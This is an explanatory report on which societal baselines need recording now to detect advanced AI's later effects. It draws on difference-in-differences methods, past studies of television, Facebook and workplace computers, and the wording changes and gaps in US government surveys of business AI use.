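# Which societal baselines must be measured now to detect the effects of advanced AI later

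## What a baseline is and how an effect is read from it

A baseline is a measurement of how things stood before a change, taken so that later measurements can be compared with it. For example, a doctor notes a patient's blood pressure before prescribing a drug, and climate scientists measure warming against temperatures that earlier observers recorded. A societal baseline measures some part of social life, such as how many people an occupation employs, how long a task takes, how much of the text online comes from humans, how many papers scientists publish, or how often attackers break into computer systems.

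Artificial intelligence (AI) may be changing jobs, news, science, political opinion and cybersecurity all at once. OpenAI launched the chat assistant ChatGPT in November 2022, and by late 2026 more than a billion people were using AI tools. Anyone who wants to say in 2030 what AI did to any of these areas will need records from before it had much effect. Some of those records exist because somebody kept them for another reason, some were never made, and some can still be made. *Assessing National Information Ecosystems* (Wanless, Lai and Hicks, 2025) points out that it is very hard to know what a new technology changed without knowing what came before it, and that researchers have done little of this groundwork for the information networks of whole countries.

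### Baseline, counterfactual and comparison group

Suppose a family insulates its attic in the fall. Heating cost $900 the winter before, which is the baseline, and $700 the winter after. The insulation may not account for the whole $200 difference, because the second winter may have been milder. To measure the insulation's effect, the family needs to know what heating the same house would have cost that second winter without it. This figure is called the counterfactual. The family can only estimate it, because the house was insulated that winter.

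The neighbors, who have a similar house but did not insulate their attic, paid $900 the first winter and $780 the second. They are the comparison group, so the change in their bills is roughly the effect of the weather. The mild winter saved them $120 and probably saved the family about as much, so the insulation probably saved the family about $80.

People who evaluate AI often don't compare the results with those of similar groups that did not adopt it. *Research design in practice* gives the example of a researcher who compares a business unit's productivity in the 16 weeks before an AI tool arrives with its productivity in the 16 weeks after. A new local manager or a regional strike in the same months would spoil the comparison. A before-and-after comparison can also mislead when outcomes were already changing. In a case from *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025), such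 a comparison gives the wrong answer about an algorithm. Extending the earlier trend shows that the algorithm did harm.

"Baseline" can also mean a standard for judging whether a score is good enough, which causes some confusion. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in Australia of indicators of how well a country could withstand AI-related risks. It names baselining as the chief practical difficulty, because there was no ideal level and there were no scores for other countries to compare with Australia's. Measuring change over time doesn't require such a standard. An Australian score from 2025 can serve as a baseline for 2028 even if nobody knows whether it was a good score.

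### Difference-in-differences

Economists call the neighbors' arithmetic difference-in-differences. They take the change in the group that the technology reached and subtract the change over the same period in a group that it did not reach. With $E$ for the affected group, $C$ for the comparison group, and 0 and 1 for before and after:

$$\text{effect} = (E_1 - E_0) - (C_1 - C_0)$$

An occupation is "exposed" if AI could do or help with many of its tasks. In an invented example, employment in the exposed occupations and in all the others is set to 100 in the baseline year. Three years later, it is 94 in the exposed occupations and 103 in the others. The changes are −6 and +3, so AI has apparently reduced employment in the exposed occupations by nine points (−6 − 3 = −9).

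The subtraction substitutes an observable number for an unobservable one. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) sets out the standard case of two groups and two dates. $Y(1)$ is the outcome with the technology, $Y(0)$ is the outcome without it, and the effect is the average of $Y(1) - Y(0)$ in the group that got the technology. For the exposed occupations after three years, $Y(1)$ is 94 and $Y(0)$ cannot be observed. Researchers estimate it by assuming parallel trends, which *Using Multiple Pre-treatment Periods to Improve Difference-in-Differences and Staggered Adoption Design* (2021) defines as the assumption that, without the treatment, the treated group would have followed the same trend as the control group. The other occupations gained 3, so under this assumption the exposed ones would also have gained 3 and reached 103. The estimated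 effect is 94 − 103 = −9.

That assumption is often false, and one can sometimes see that it's false by looking further back. Suppose somebody also has employment figures from three years before the baseline year:

| | Three years before | Baseline year | Three years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupations | 106 | 100 | 94 |
| Other occupations | 100 | 100 | 103 |
| Gap | +6 | 0 | −9 |

The exposed occupations were already losing 2 points a year relative to the others before AI arrived. Economists use the term pre-trend for a gap that was already widening or narrowing before the change being studied. If this pre-trend continued, it accounts for −6 of the −9 points and leaves −3. Estimating it requires the data in the left-hand column.

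Subtracting the old trend also requires an assumption, that the trend would have continued. If the earlier decline came from, for example, a wave of outsourcing that had ended by the baseline year, there is nothing to subtract and the estimate remains −9. The data alone can't show whether the trend would have continued, so a careful researcher reports both figures and explains which is more plausible.

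Many earlier readings help show how large a change has to be before it stands out. *Using Pre-Trends for Inference in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) defines, for each date, the change in the gap between the two groups. At every date before the treatment, that change is whatever the gap does by itself. At the treatment date, it is whatever the gap would have done by itself plus the effect. In the example, the gap moved by 3 points a year after AI arrived, against 2 a year before. A change of −3 would look new if the earlier yearly changes were −2, −2 and −2, but ordinary if they were −5, +1 and −2.

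Short or noisy records also make it easy to miss a real difference between the two groups' earlier trends. Researchers commonly test for such a difference and proceed if it is not statistically significant. *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) instead requires researchers to provide evidence that any difference was negligible. It applies this approach to data from a well-known 2004 study by Di Tella and Schargrodsky on police protection and car theft in Buenos Aires, and concludes that the published effect may be only a difference in trends that the usual test could not detect.

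Two further conditions matter for AI in particular. First, the baseline year must come before people react to the technology, including in anticipation of it. If employers had already slowed hiring because they expected AI to do the work, the baseline is too low and the measured effect too small. Second, AI must not affect the comparison group. Suppose AI also lowered the figure for the other occupations by 2 points, so that it would have reached 105 without AI. Leaving the pre-trend aside, the true effect on the exposed occupations is then −11, but the formula still gives −9. Contamination like this, where members of the comparison group also use the technology, makes the measured effect too small. Displacement can make it too large. If one of the three points that the other occupations gained came from people who had left exposed jobs, the true effect is −8. Contamination and displacement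 could easily happen at once.

### How a baseline gets lost

Societal baselines get lost in the same ways that could have kept the family with the attic from learning anything. The family could have thrown out the old bills, the utility could have switched from reading meters to estimating consumption, or the neighbors could have insulated their attic the same fall.

Some baselines were never recorded. In most offices, for example, nobody timed how long a civil servant took in 2021 to read and summarize a stack of consultation responses. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* lists this among the special difficulties of AI, which takes over complex or subjective work that organizations never measured and makes possible new activities for which the relevant baseline is unclear. The guidance tells evaluators to work out which baseline data they can still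 collect retrospectively. This tends to be possible where an activity left a trace for some other purpose, as hiring does in payroll files, but not where it existed only in people's habits and memories. People can describe how they worked four years ago, but their use of AI since then will affect how they remember it. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book*, the British government's general handbook on evaluation, warns that leaving data collection until an intervention is over may limit what evaluators can do.

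Sometimes a record exists but breaks partway through. A survey might ask workers in 2024 whether they used AI at work, and in 2026 whether they used AI at work "including features built into other software". If the share rises from 20% to 35%, the increase could come from adoption, the new wording, or both. Statisticians call this a series break, and it's easy to repair if they act in time. They put the old question to half of the 2026 sample and the new question to the other half. If the old wording yields 25%, then 5 points of the rise come from adoption and 10 from the change in wording. Separating the two is much harder a year later, when the old question has been retired. This is the practical reason Wanless and colleagues list repeatability among their requirements for a baseline measure.

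Sometimes the old figures are fine but no comparison group is left. A company or ministry that controls access to a tool can create one. The UK government recommends randomizing who gets access, or when they get it, or, if everybody already has it, who receives encouragement and training to use it. Nobody can do any of this for a free chat assistant across a whole country, so researchers compare heavy users with light ones, or early adopters with late ones. These comparisons can measure what additional use does, but not an effect that falls on users and non-users alike, such as a change in what employers expect from every applicant.

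### Who used AI, and what happened

Detecting an effect of AI requires records of outcomes (employment, wages, papers, incidents) and records of who used AI, how much and for what. Governments have long kept outcome records for some subjects. Records of use are newer and less complete, and researchers often substitute occupational exposure scores, which estimate how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or help with. These scores don't measure whether anyone in the occupation has used AI. *Predicting AI’s Impact on Work*, a review from the British research organization GovAI, rates exposure scores as a broad but imprecise guide to effects on the labor market.

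The invented effect of −3 means different things depending on how many employers in the exposed occupations adopted AI. If only a third did, and the rest carried on as before, employment among the adopters fell by about 9 points. If nearly all did, it fell by about 3. Forecasts of what happens once every employer adopts AI would therefore be very different in the two cases, even though the employment figures are the same.

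A record of AI use alone is also insufficient. Edelman, in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, reports from polls by the research group Epoch AI and Ipsos that the share of American adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. These figures are valuable, and a yes-or-no question about AI use would have missed much of the increase, but they don't show what those people produced, earned or believed. To connect use to outcomes, the records of each have to cover the same people, firms or occupations and sort them into the same categories, which they usually don't.

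A record of AI use also needs the date and the name of the model. In *Lessons from an AI Sprint*, Wendering et al. (2025) describe an experiment that was out of date before it began, because a week earlier OpenAI had released a new generation of models that could reason at length and did better on most tasks. They write that every causal estimate is specific to the time it was measured. A column that records only "used AI" combines quite different technologies.

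### What "before" can mean in December 2026

There is no single date before which AI was absent. The useful question is which systems a baseline predates.

The period before chat assistants ended in November 2022, so a baseline for it can now only be rebuilt from whatever records people happened to keep. In practice, the period ended later in some countries than in others. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports Gallup polling from 37 countries in which adoption varied widely. A country that adopted AI late has a longer pre-AI period and can sometimes serve as a comparison group for one that adopted it early. Even within the United States, economists still disagree about when AI began to affect hiring.

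AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision, came later. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in an international statement of research priorities known as the Singapore Consensus, date the sharp rise in their deployment to 2025, which ended the period before widespread agents. The number of users stayed small for a while. In March 2026, Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million*, reported that figure for OpenAI's programming agent. By the end of September, Codex and the newer ChatGPT Work together had more than 35 million weekly users, according to *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (新浪网, 2026), a report on the Chinese portal Sina. The two figures cover different products, so they don't give an exact growth rate. The 35 million is about 3% of ChatGPT's weekly audience of more than 1.2 billion. For software developers, a clean baseline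 from before agents has to date from early 2025 or earlier. For most other occupations, a record from late 2025 is probably nearly as good, and people whom agents have not reached are still easy to find.

Researchers can still take a baseline before more capable systems arrive. In 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a statement, reported in The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare*, that AI could become "radically more powerful" within a decade. A baseline taken this winter will describe the world before such systems but after chat assistants became ordinary. Suppose AI has already lowered an outcome for some group of occupations by 3 points and lowers it by another 5 by 2030. The effect is −5 measured from 2026 and −8 measured from 2022. Both are correct, provided nobody presents the −5 as the whole effect of AI.

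OpenAI announced at the end of July 2026 that its models had more than a billion active users, a count that, as CTV News noted, covered all its products. In September it reported 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* explains why neither figure is a count of people. Under the method that OpenAI's researchers described in 2025, the company counts signed-in users by login and everyone else by browser cookie, so one person with two accounts, or a phone and a laptop, can be counted twice. It's also unclear when OpenAI began to include visitors who had not signed in, so the best-known series on the spread of AI may contain a break.

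Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI. With a world population a little above 8 billion, that leaves perhaps one and a half billion users across all companies' products, which fits reasonably well with OpenAI's figure. The 6.8 billion are a poor comparison group for most purposes, since many of them don't use the internet at all. A farmer without internet access differs too much from an accountant in Ohio to show what would have happened to the accountant without AI.

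### Early calls to measure

In April 2017, five years before ChatGPT, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson called for this kind of record in *Nature*. They had just chaired a US National Academies committee on information technology and work, and they wrote that policymakers were "flying blind". Scientific American reprinted the article as *We Must Track How Technology Is Changing Work*. For example, they wrote that the Current Population Survey, a standard source of US government data on jobs, did not accurately capture the rise of temporary work because it did not include the right questions. They wanted governments to combine their own surveys and tax data with data companies already collect, through a trusted broker who would protect privacy. They said company data would not be enough by itself, since their analysis found that Java programmers were well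 represented on LinkedIn but truck drivers were not.

Mitchell and Brynjolfsson also saw the value of a comparison group. In 2008 Oregon ran short of money for public health insurance and allocated the places by lottery. This unintentionally created two groups that differed only by chance, so researchers could measure the effect of insurance on preventive screening by comparing them. Mitchell and Brynjolfsson thought governments could create such groups deliberately, often at little or no cost, whenever they introduce a program in stages.

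In July 2025, Hauser, Light, Shelmerdine and Blumenau wrote about the subject again in *Nature*, in "Why evaluating the impact of AI needs to start now". By the end of that month, ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users.

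## What earlier technologies show about baselines taken in time and too late

How well researchers could measure the effects of earlier technologies on society depended largely on what had been recorded beforehand. Psychologists tested the residents of a Canadian town shortly before television reached it. Economists studying Facebook used a student health survey that happened to cover the years of its arrival. Economists studying computers at work had good data on who used them but very little on what those people had earned before.

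### Television in three Canadian towns

In 1973 a small town in British Columbia still had no television reception. The psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams and her colleagues called it Notel and studied it alongside two other small towns that already had television. Unitel received only the Canadian public broadcaster, CBC, and Multitel received CBC and the three main US networks. Notel then got CBC. According to Preston's (1987) review of the resulting book, *The Impact of Television* (1986), the team did most of its studies about six months before television came to Notel and again two years after. The studies covered reading, children's thinking, aggression, community activities, the use of other media, and how adults saw themselves and their town.

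The team had to collect most of this itself, because schools don't normally keep creativity scores or records of how often children hit each other at recess. For Harrison's *The relationship of television viewing to creativity and intelligence*, 160 children in Grades 4 and 7 across the three towns took tests. For Joy's *Television exposure and children's aggressive behaviour* (1978), observers in the school grounds coded the physical and verbal aggression of 120 children in 1973 and 120 in 1975. Aggression rose significantly in Notel but did not change significantly in Unitel or Multitel. Ratings by teachers and classmates generally agreed with the observations.

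Unitel and Multitel already had television, but they could serve as comparison towns because they had the same channels in 1975 as in 1973. Difference-in-differences only needs a comparison group whose exposure did not change. This could be useful for AI, because people it has not reached are getting scarcer, while people whose use is steady may not be. Such a comparison works only if the earlier exposure has finished having its effect, because otherwise the technology is still changing the comparison group.

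Only one town got television during the study, so anything else that happened to Notel's children in those two years, such as a change of school principal, would look like an effect of television. The team also took only one round of measurements before television arrived, so nobody can check whether the towns were already on different trends. *A Review of Research on the Impact of Violence in Entertainment Media*, which the US Federal Trade Commission published in 2000, describes the study as the best controlled of its type, but also lists findings that are hard to reconcile with violent programs being the cause. Children in Unitel were about as aggressive as those in Multitel, who could watch the more violent US channels. In both towns, how much television a child watched in the first round did not predict the child's aggression two years later. Joy's explanation was that the Notel children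 found television exciting because they weren't used to it. Some of the increase might then have worn off, although Joy expected it to last because children also learn from television that aggression is acceptable.

Even so, researchers had little else to turn to. In *Bowling Alone* (2000), the political scientist Robert Putnam argued that television had helped draw Americans away from clubs and community life. The economist Olken points out that Putnam acknowledged there was little causal evidence for this and relied on a single study, Williams's, to establish the link. Tens of millions of American households bought a television in the 1950s, but apparently nobody studied an American town before and after television arrived, as Williams's team did in Notel. Olken later found that Indonesian villages had about 7% fewer social groups for each extra channel they could receive.

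### Facebook and a survey that began for other reasons

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other US colleges in groups over the next two and a half years. Students needed an email address from a listed college to join. Facebook opened to the general public in September 2006.

*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combined these dates with the National College Health Assessment, a survey that college health professionals developed in 1998. The survey asked students about their physical and mental health, alcohol, drugs and sex, and what they believed other students did. Its questions stayed the same from spring 2000 to spring 2008, a period that covered 17 rounds and more than 430,000 responses. Eight of those rounds took place before Facebook existed.

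Braghieri and colleagues had to reconstruct most of the dates when Facebook arrived at each college. Earlier researchers had published the dates for the first 100 colleges. For another 675, the team used the Wayback Machine, an online archive of web pages, to look up old copies of Facebook's front page, which listed the newest colleges. For the months they needed, the archive had a copy every day and a half on average, so the dates should be right to within about two days. In fall 2005 Facebook moved the list to a page that the archive copied too rarely to be useful.

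Their basic model extends difference-in-differences to many groups and dates:

$$Y_{igt} = \alpha_g + \delta_t + \beta \, F_{gt} + \text{controls} + \epsilon_{igt}$$

$Y$ is the mental health score of student $i$, whose college belongs to group $g$, in survey round $t$. A higher score means worse mental health. The term $\alpha_g$ accounts for lasting differences between groups of colleges, and $\delta_t$ accounts for anything that affected all students in the same round, such as a bad job market. $F$ is 1 if the college had Facebook by then and 0 if not, so $\beta$ is the extra change that came with Facebook. Lasting differences mattered because the colleges that got Facebook first were more selective and their students already had worse mental health. The economists also had enough early rounds to check whether the groups were already on different trends.

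"Social Media and Mental Health" found that Facebook worsened students' mental health scores by 0.085 standard deviations, enough to move the average student from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile of poor mental health. The paper estimates that this is equivalent to depression rising from 25 to 27 students in every 100. It also calculates, under what it calls relatively strong assumptions, that Facebook accounts for about 24% of the increase in severe depression among college students over two decades. I am less confident in that figure than in the 0.085, since it depends on how far effects from around 2005 carry over to later years.

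The survey had no question about social media, so nobody knows which students used Facebook. This did little harm because nearly all of them used it. By September 2005, the first 100 colleges to get Facebook had 86 users for every 100 undergraduates.

Braghieri and colleagues' study came out 18 years after Facebook began, and it examined an early version of the site, then called *Thefacebook*, that was a different product. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that the US Surgeon General cited the study in an advisory on young people and social media, although the site in the study had no feed of content and no general photo sharing. Braghieri and colleagues give a similar warning. Their baseline let them measure the effect of the early site, but measuring the effect of later features would have required a baseline taken just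 before those features arrived.

### Computers at work and the pencil problem

The US Current Population Survey included extra questions about computers in October 1984 and October 1989. The share of workers who used a computer at work rose from 24.6% to 37.4% over that period. In *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, a working paper published as an article in 1993, Krueger (1991) used the answers to study whether computers raised their users' pay.

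Krueger found that workers who used a computer in 1989 earned 38% more per hour than those who did not. Much of that gap had other causes, such as computer users having more schooling. The gap fell to 21% when he compared workers with similar education, experience and other characteristics, and to 18% when he also compared them within broad occupational groups. Using finer occupations reduced it to about 14%, and adding industries reduced it to about 11%. Since the estimate fell each time he added information about the workers, it might have fallen further if the survey had recorded more.

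Krueger knew this and tried to account for it. If computer users earned more only because of the kind of people they were, people who used a computer only at home should have earned a similar premium. They earned 7% more than non-users, while people who used one only at work earned about 18% more. Among secretaries, a fairly uniform group, users earned 9% more in 1989. Krueger also telephoned temporary employment agencies, which reported typical pay of $12.77 an hour for secretaries with computer skills and $9.14 for those without. He tentatively concluded that using a computer raised pay. But of all the tasks people did on computers, electronic mail was associated with the highest pay, and Krueger thought this was probably because senior executives often used it.

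In 1997 the economists John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke applied the same kind of analysis to surveys of German workers and found a pay premium for using a pencil similar to the one for using a computer. Employers don't pay extra for the ability to use a pencil. People who write at work tend to have jobs or abilities that pay better anyway, and the same could be true of people who use computers. A survey of users and non-users at one point in time can't separate the effect of a tool from the reasons some people have it, so the pencil result leaves open whether computers affected pay.

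The American data lacked each worker's pay before they started using a computer. *New Technologies, Wages, and Worker Selection* (Entorf, Gollac and Kramarz, 1999) used French data that followed the same people over time and matched them with their firms. Computer users in France earned 15–20% more than non-users, much as in the United States, but most of that gap existed before they got computers. The return to using one was about 2% in France, though it could have been different in the United States.

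*The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited* (Spitz-Oener, 2007) reports that research on whether using a computer raises pay effectively stopped after the pencil result, and resumed only with a newer round of the same German survey. By then most workers spent a substantial part of the day at a computer. A 2026 survey that finds AI users earn more than other people will have the same problem as Krueger's, unless its answers can be linked to what the same people earned before.

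### Would a large effect show up anyway?

Some effects of advanced AI would be obvious without new baselines, because governments already publish statistics on jobs, wages, health and crime. When the US unemployment rate went from under 5% in March 2020 to more than 14% in April, nobody needed a new baseline to notice the change or connect it to the pandemic. The government had measured unemployment every month for decades, the jump was many times larger than the usual monthly change, and little else happened in those weeks that could have caused it. If AI put a tenth of the workforce out of work in a few months, the same statistics would show it.

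Old statistics can also reveal slower effects if a technology reaches different places at different times. Gentzkow (2006), in *Television and Voter Turnout*, used voting records and differences in when television arrived to show that it significantly reduced turnout in the United States. The baseline already existed because election officials routinely count votes, but the study came about half a century after television did. Like the Facebook study, it also depended on a staggered arrival, whereas ChatGPT became available in most of the world at the same time. Researchers will need records of use to know which places took it up early.

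A data series can show a large change but leave its cause in doubt when there is no sudden jump or staggered arrival of a technology to help identify it. Krueger reports that American college graduates earned 38% more than high school graduates in 1979 and 55% more in 1989. The rise was plain in the official data, but some economists blamed international competition and others blamed new technology. Krueger estimated that computers could account for between a third and a half of the increase in the return to education. Autor, Katz and Krueger (1997), in *Computing Inequality*, put computers' possible contribution to the faster growth in demand for skilled workers since 1970 at 30–50%. But *Computers and the Wage Structure* argues that most of the growth in inequality came in the early 1980s, too early for computers to have been the main cause. In 1984, fewer than 10% of American workplaces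 had a personal computer.

Other effects are too thinly spread for anyone to notice. Two percent of all college students is a very large number of people, but in a lecture hall of 50, the Facebook result amounts to one more student with depression, in addition to the 12 or 13 who would have had it anyway. No professor could see that, and most surveys couldn't detect it. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.085 standard deviations by comparing two groups before and after, a researcher would need about 17,000 responses, even if each student's answers were independent of everyone else's.

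Some effects also fall on things for which no data series exists, such as aggression on school grounds before 1973. Better tools for analyzing old data can't help in those cases.

### Choosing what to measure

Someone who accepts all this may still doubt that anyone can pick the right indicators in advance. College health professionals developed their survey in 1998, six years before Facebook launched. If asked then to list the technologies whose effects they should prepare for, they would almost certainly have left it out.

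The survey's designers didn't need to predict Facebook, because they asked about many things and kept asking. Some of their questions turned out to be useful in ways they could hardly have intended. For example, questions about what students believed their peers did helped Braghieri and colleagues work out how Facebook caused harm. After Facebook arrived, students' beliefs about how much their peers drank changed, but their beliefs about peers' use of other drugs did not. Posts on Facebook at the time often showed drinking, so this fits the idea that students were comparing their own lives with what they saw there. Williams's team also studied a wide range of subjects, including reading and community activities.

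Measuring many indicators makes false positives more likely. If a researcher tests 20 indicators that a technology did not affect, using the usual 5% threshold, one of them will on average appear to have changed. Braghieri and colleagues combined every question about recent mental health into a single index, so that they could not pick the ones that gave a striking result. Researchers setting up a baseline today can go further and publish their choice of main outcomes before the later data come in.

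Measuring who uses the technology and how much is a safe choice whatever the effects turn out to be. The health survey lacked this information, and the economists could do without it only because nearly every student joined Facebook within months.

Broad surveys also provide a baseline for unexpected changes only if their questions stay the same. After spring 2008, the college health association revised its survey so heavily that later answers are hard to compare with earlier ones. Smartphones spread among students over the next few years, and anyone using this survey to study their effects has to start with data from the revised version.

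## Surveys of firms and workers: who uses AI, and for which tasks

The United States has better records of AI use than it had of computer use in the 1980s, when Krueger's data showed who used a computer at work but almost nothing about what those people had earned before. The Census Bureau began asking businesses about AI in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, and several surveys now ask workers as well. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) describes enormous progress since 2017, when Mitchell and Brynjolfsson complained of "flying blind", but identifies the measurement of tasks as an area that still needs substantial work.

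### Why tasks are the thing to record

A job consists of many tasks, and AI usually speeds up or takes over only some of them. Suppose a paralegal spends 15 hours a week reviewing contracts, 10 drafting letters and 15 dealing with clients and courts. AI cuts the contract review to 5 hours, and the paralegal spends the 10 hours saved on clients, for the same pay. Employment statistics would not show this change, but a record of hours by task would show that a quarter of the working week had shifted from contracts to clients.

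Hours alone can mislead, so a good record also covers who does the task, how well, and at what price. If the firm's lawyers start reviewing contracts themselves with AI, the paralegals' review hours fall to zero even though people at the firm still do the work. A five-hour review that misses more bad clauses is worse than a careful 15-hour one. And a freelance translator might work the same hours as before at half the old rate per word, a change that headcounts and hours would not show.

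The main American record of tasks is O*NET, a Department of Labor database that profiles more than 900 occupations. Researchers build many of their AI exposure scores from it. Beech (2026) points out in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* that O*NET updates each occupation infrequently, from an average of only 71 observations, and that some of its data date from 2006. If half of 71 respondents perform a task, the share of the whole occupation that performs it could be anywhere from 38% to 62%.

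O*NET updates its occupation profiles too slowly to be a good way of detecting what AI has changed. However, profiles that haven't been updated since 2022 are useful because they still describe work before chat assistants. They list an occupation's tasks and rate their importance, but they don't give the hours spent on those tasks or the quality or price of the work.

The American Time Use Survey, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) runs every year, records how many hours participants spend on each activity over a whole day. But it treats time on the job as more or less one activity, so it shows when people worked but not what they did. *Measuring the Economic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the American Economic Association's summary of a working session of 40 economists and other experts, describes another possible source. In the Current Population Survey, the main government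 survey of jobs, people describe their usual duties in their own words. Answers from before 2022 might show which duties people thought worth naming then.

Researchers can use these sources to reconstruct a rough list of the tasks people did at work before chat assistants, but mostly not how long each task took. Surveys can still record how long tasks take today. For tasks that AI does badly or that few people yet use it for, a figure from this winter should be nearly as good a baseline as one from 2021.

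### What the American surveys collect

Five surveys supply most of the evidence on AI at work:

| Survey | Who answers | How often | Delay | Questions about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual Business Survey | 300,000 to 850,000 firms sampled | Yearly | About two years | A changing set since 2018 |
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) | 200,000 firms sampled per round | Every two weeks | Under a month | Use in the past two weeks, since fall 2023, plus two longer supplements |
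| Current Population Survey | About 60,000 households | Monthly | About a month | None |
| Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey | Households | Every two months | Some months | Use for 11 work tasks, frequency, hours saved |
| Real-Time Population Survey | 2,500 to 5,000 people per wave in 2024 | Several waves a year | Some months | Generative AI since August 2024, by task since August 2025 |

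The Annual Business Survey has the longest record, but its questions kept changing. The 2018 and 2021 forms listed five technologies, such as machine learning and voice recognition. The 2020 form asked about AI in innovation, and the 2022 form asked about research on AI and the extent of its use. The 2019 and 2023 forms asked whether AI had been part of the firm's processes and methods over the previous three years. The share of firms that had used it was about 3% in 2016–2018 and about 6% in 2020–2022. According to Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, a review for the Economic Innovation Group, the later figure includes firms that were only testing AI, so some of the increase may come from counting those firms.

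The 2023 Annual Business Survey form covered three years that ended just as ChatGPT appeared, so it comes closest to a final measurement of American firms before chat assistants. The Census Bureau published it in fall 2024. The survey may soon change again, because the Bureau is merging its survey of business research and development into it in 2026, according to The Census Project's *FRN on the Annual Business Survey* (2025).

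BTOS collects less detail so that it can report quickly. Each year the Census Bureau draws about 1.2 million businesses, divides them into six panels, and sends each panel the questionnaire every 12 weeks. Answering is voluntary, and only 10–15% do. According to the Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), statisticians weight the replies to correct for differences between states, industries and three size classes. The weights can't correct for AI users being more likely to reply than similar firms that don't use AI. If 16% of firms use AI, and 12% of the users reply but only 10% of the others, the survey will show 18.6%. A constant bias would do little harm to comparisons over time, but the National Academies report falling response rates on both household and business surveys, and a change in who replies can look like a change in who uses AI.

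The Current Population Survey (CPS) has the best data on outcomes, because it records each person's occupation, employment and hours, and earnings for part of the sample. It has no question about AI, so researchers score occupations by their exposure to AI. Even with such a question, the sample would be too small to estimate AI use precisely in small occupations. A sample of 60,000 workers would include about 120 from an occupation that employs one worker in 500, and a measured AI use rate of 50% could be off by nine percentage points in either direction.

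The CPS also lacks data for October 2025. Interviewers did not collect that month's round during the federal shutdown of October and November, and BLS published no unemployment rate for it. Researchers can work around one missing month in a long monthly series, but the shutdown did more damage to BTOS.

### A question reworded twice in a year

Until fall 2025, BTOS asked businesses whether they had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". A company that used it only for accounts, recruiting or marketing could reasonably answer no. From November 17, 2025, the question covered "any of its business functions", and measured use rose from 10% to 17%.

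Little of that jump can be real growth. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco note, calculates that AI use measured with the old wording grew by 68%, or about four percentage points, in the year to September 2025. At that pace, use would have grown by about half a point in the roughly six weeks between the last old reading and the first new one. The change in wording probably accounts for the other six and a half points.

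Knowing the size of the one-month jump isn't enough to make the old and new figures comparable. BTOS put use at 3.7% in September 2023. If the new question always adds seven points, that figure becomes 10.7% under the new wording, and use rose about 6 points by November 2025. If it always multiplies the old answer by 1.7, the figure becomes 6.3%, and the rise is about 11 points. The second estimate of growth is nearly twice the first, and the data don't show which is right. The factor also seems to differ between firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charts about 12% of the largest firms using AI in September 2025 under the old wording and about 30% by February 2026 under the new.

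In September 2025, the investment company Apollo published a chart in which AI use at those largest firms appeared to fall from about 14% to 12% over the summer. The drop could have been real or noise. A few more months of answers to the same question would probably have shown which, but the shutdown stopped the survey for three rounds, from October 6 to November 16, and when it resumed it no longer included the old question.

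A split sample would have prevented most of this. Each panel has 200,000 businesses, so even with a 10% response rate, splitting one panel would have yielded about 10,000 answers to each wording, enough to measure the difference between them to within about one percentage point. According to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, an economist at the Bureau opposed the change because it meant starting over and losing the ability to track growth from 2023. Ramp, an expense-management company with its own index of AI spending, supports the new wording, arguing that back-office uses matter too. The old question did miss a lot of real use, but the Bureau could have fixed that and kept the series.

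Answers to the old and new questions may still be partly comparable. A longer supplement on AI, sent out with the new question, asked separately about producing goods, providing services and 13 other functions. Firms that ticked either of the first two are roughly those the old question was meant to count, although the supplement asked about the past six months rather than the past two weeks.

Eleven months later the wording changed again. Since October 19, 2026, to comply with an executive order, BTOS has asked businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that people formerly called it AI. The examples also changed, from technical terms like "natural language processing" to familiar uses such as marketing, coding and customer service. The new name may discourage respondents from reporting use, or the new examples may prompt them to report it, and a shift in the results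 won't show which happened. There was no gap this time, and because each panel returns every 12 weeks, analysts can compare the same firm's answers in July or August with its answers in October.

Use was still climbing under the first new wording. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports a range of 17–20% from December 2025 to May 2026. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* puts the Bureau's figure for the two weeks to October 4 at 24.6%, the last reading unaffected by the second change.

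The statistical agencies are revising the codes they use to classify occupations, which will cause the next break in the data. They should finish in 2028, according to the American Economic Association's summary. None of the current codes, which date from 2018, refers to AI. New codes would help describe the work people do in 2030, but comparing an occupation then with the same occupation in 2022 will require a sample of jobs coded under both systems.

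### Why estimates for 2025 run from 9% to 78%

Goldschlag collected estimates of the share of American businesses that used AI in 2025. They ranged from 9% to 78%, mostly because the surveys counted different things.

The 9% is the year's average on the old BTOS question. Counting AI use in any business function gives 18%. That figure counts every firm equally, regardless of size, and large firms use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), by the Census Bureau economists behind the BTOS supplement, reports that weighting firms by employment raises the 18% to 32%. Some workers also use AI at firms that have not formally adopted it. Workers use AI for their tasks at 23% of firms, or 41% when weighted by employment.

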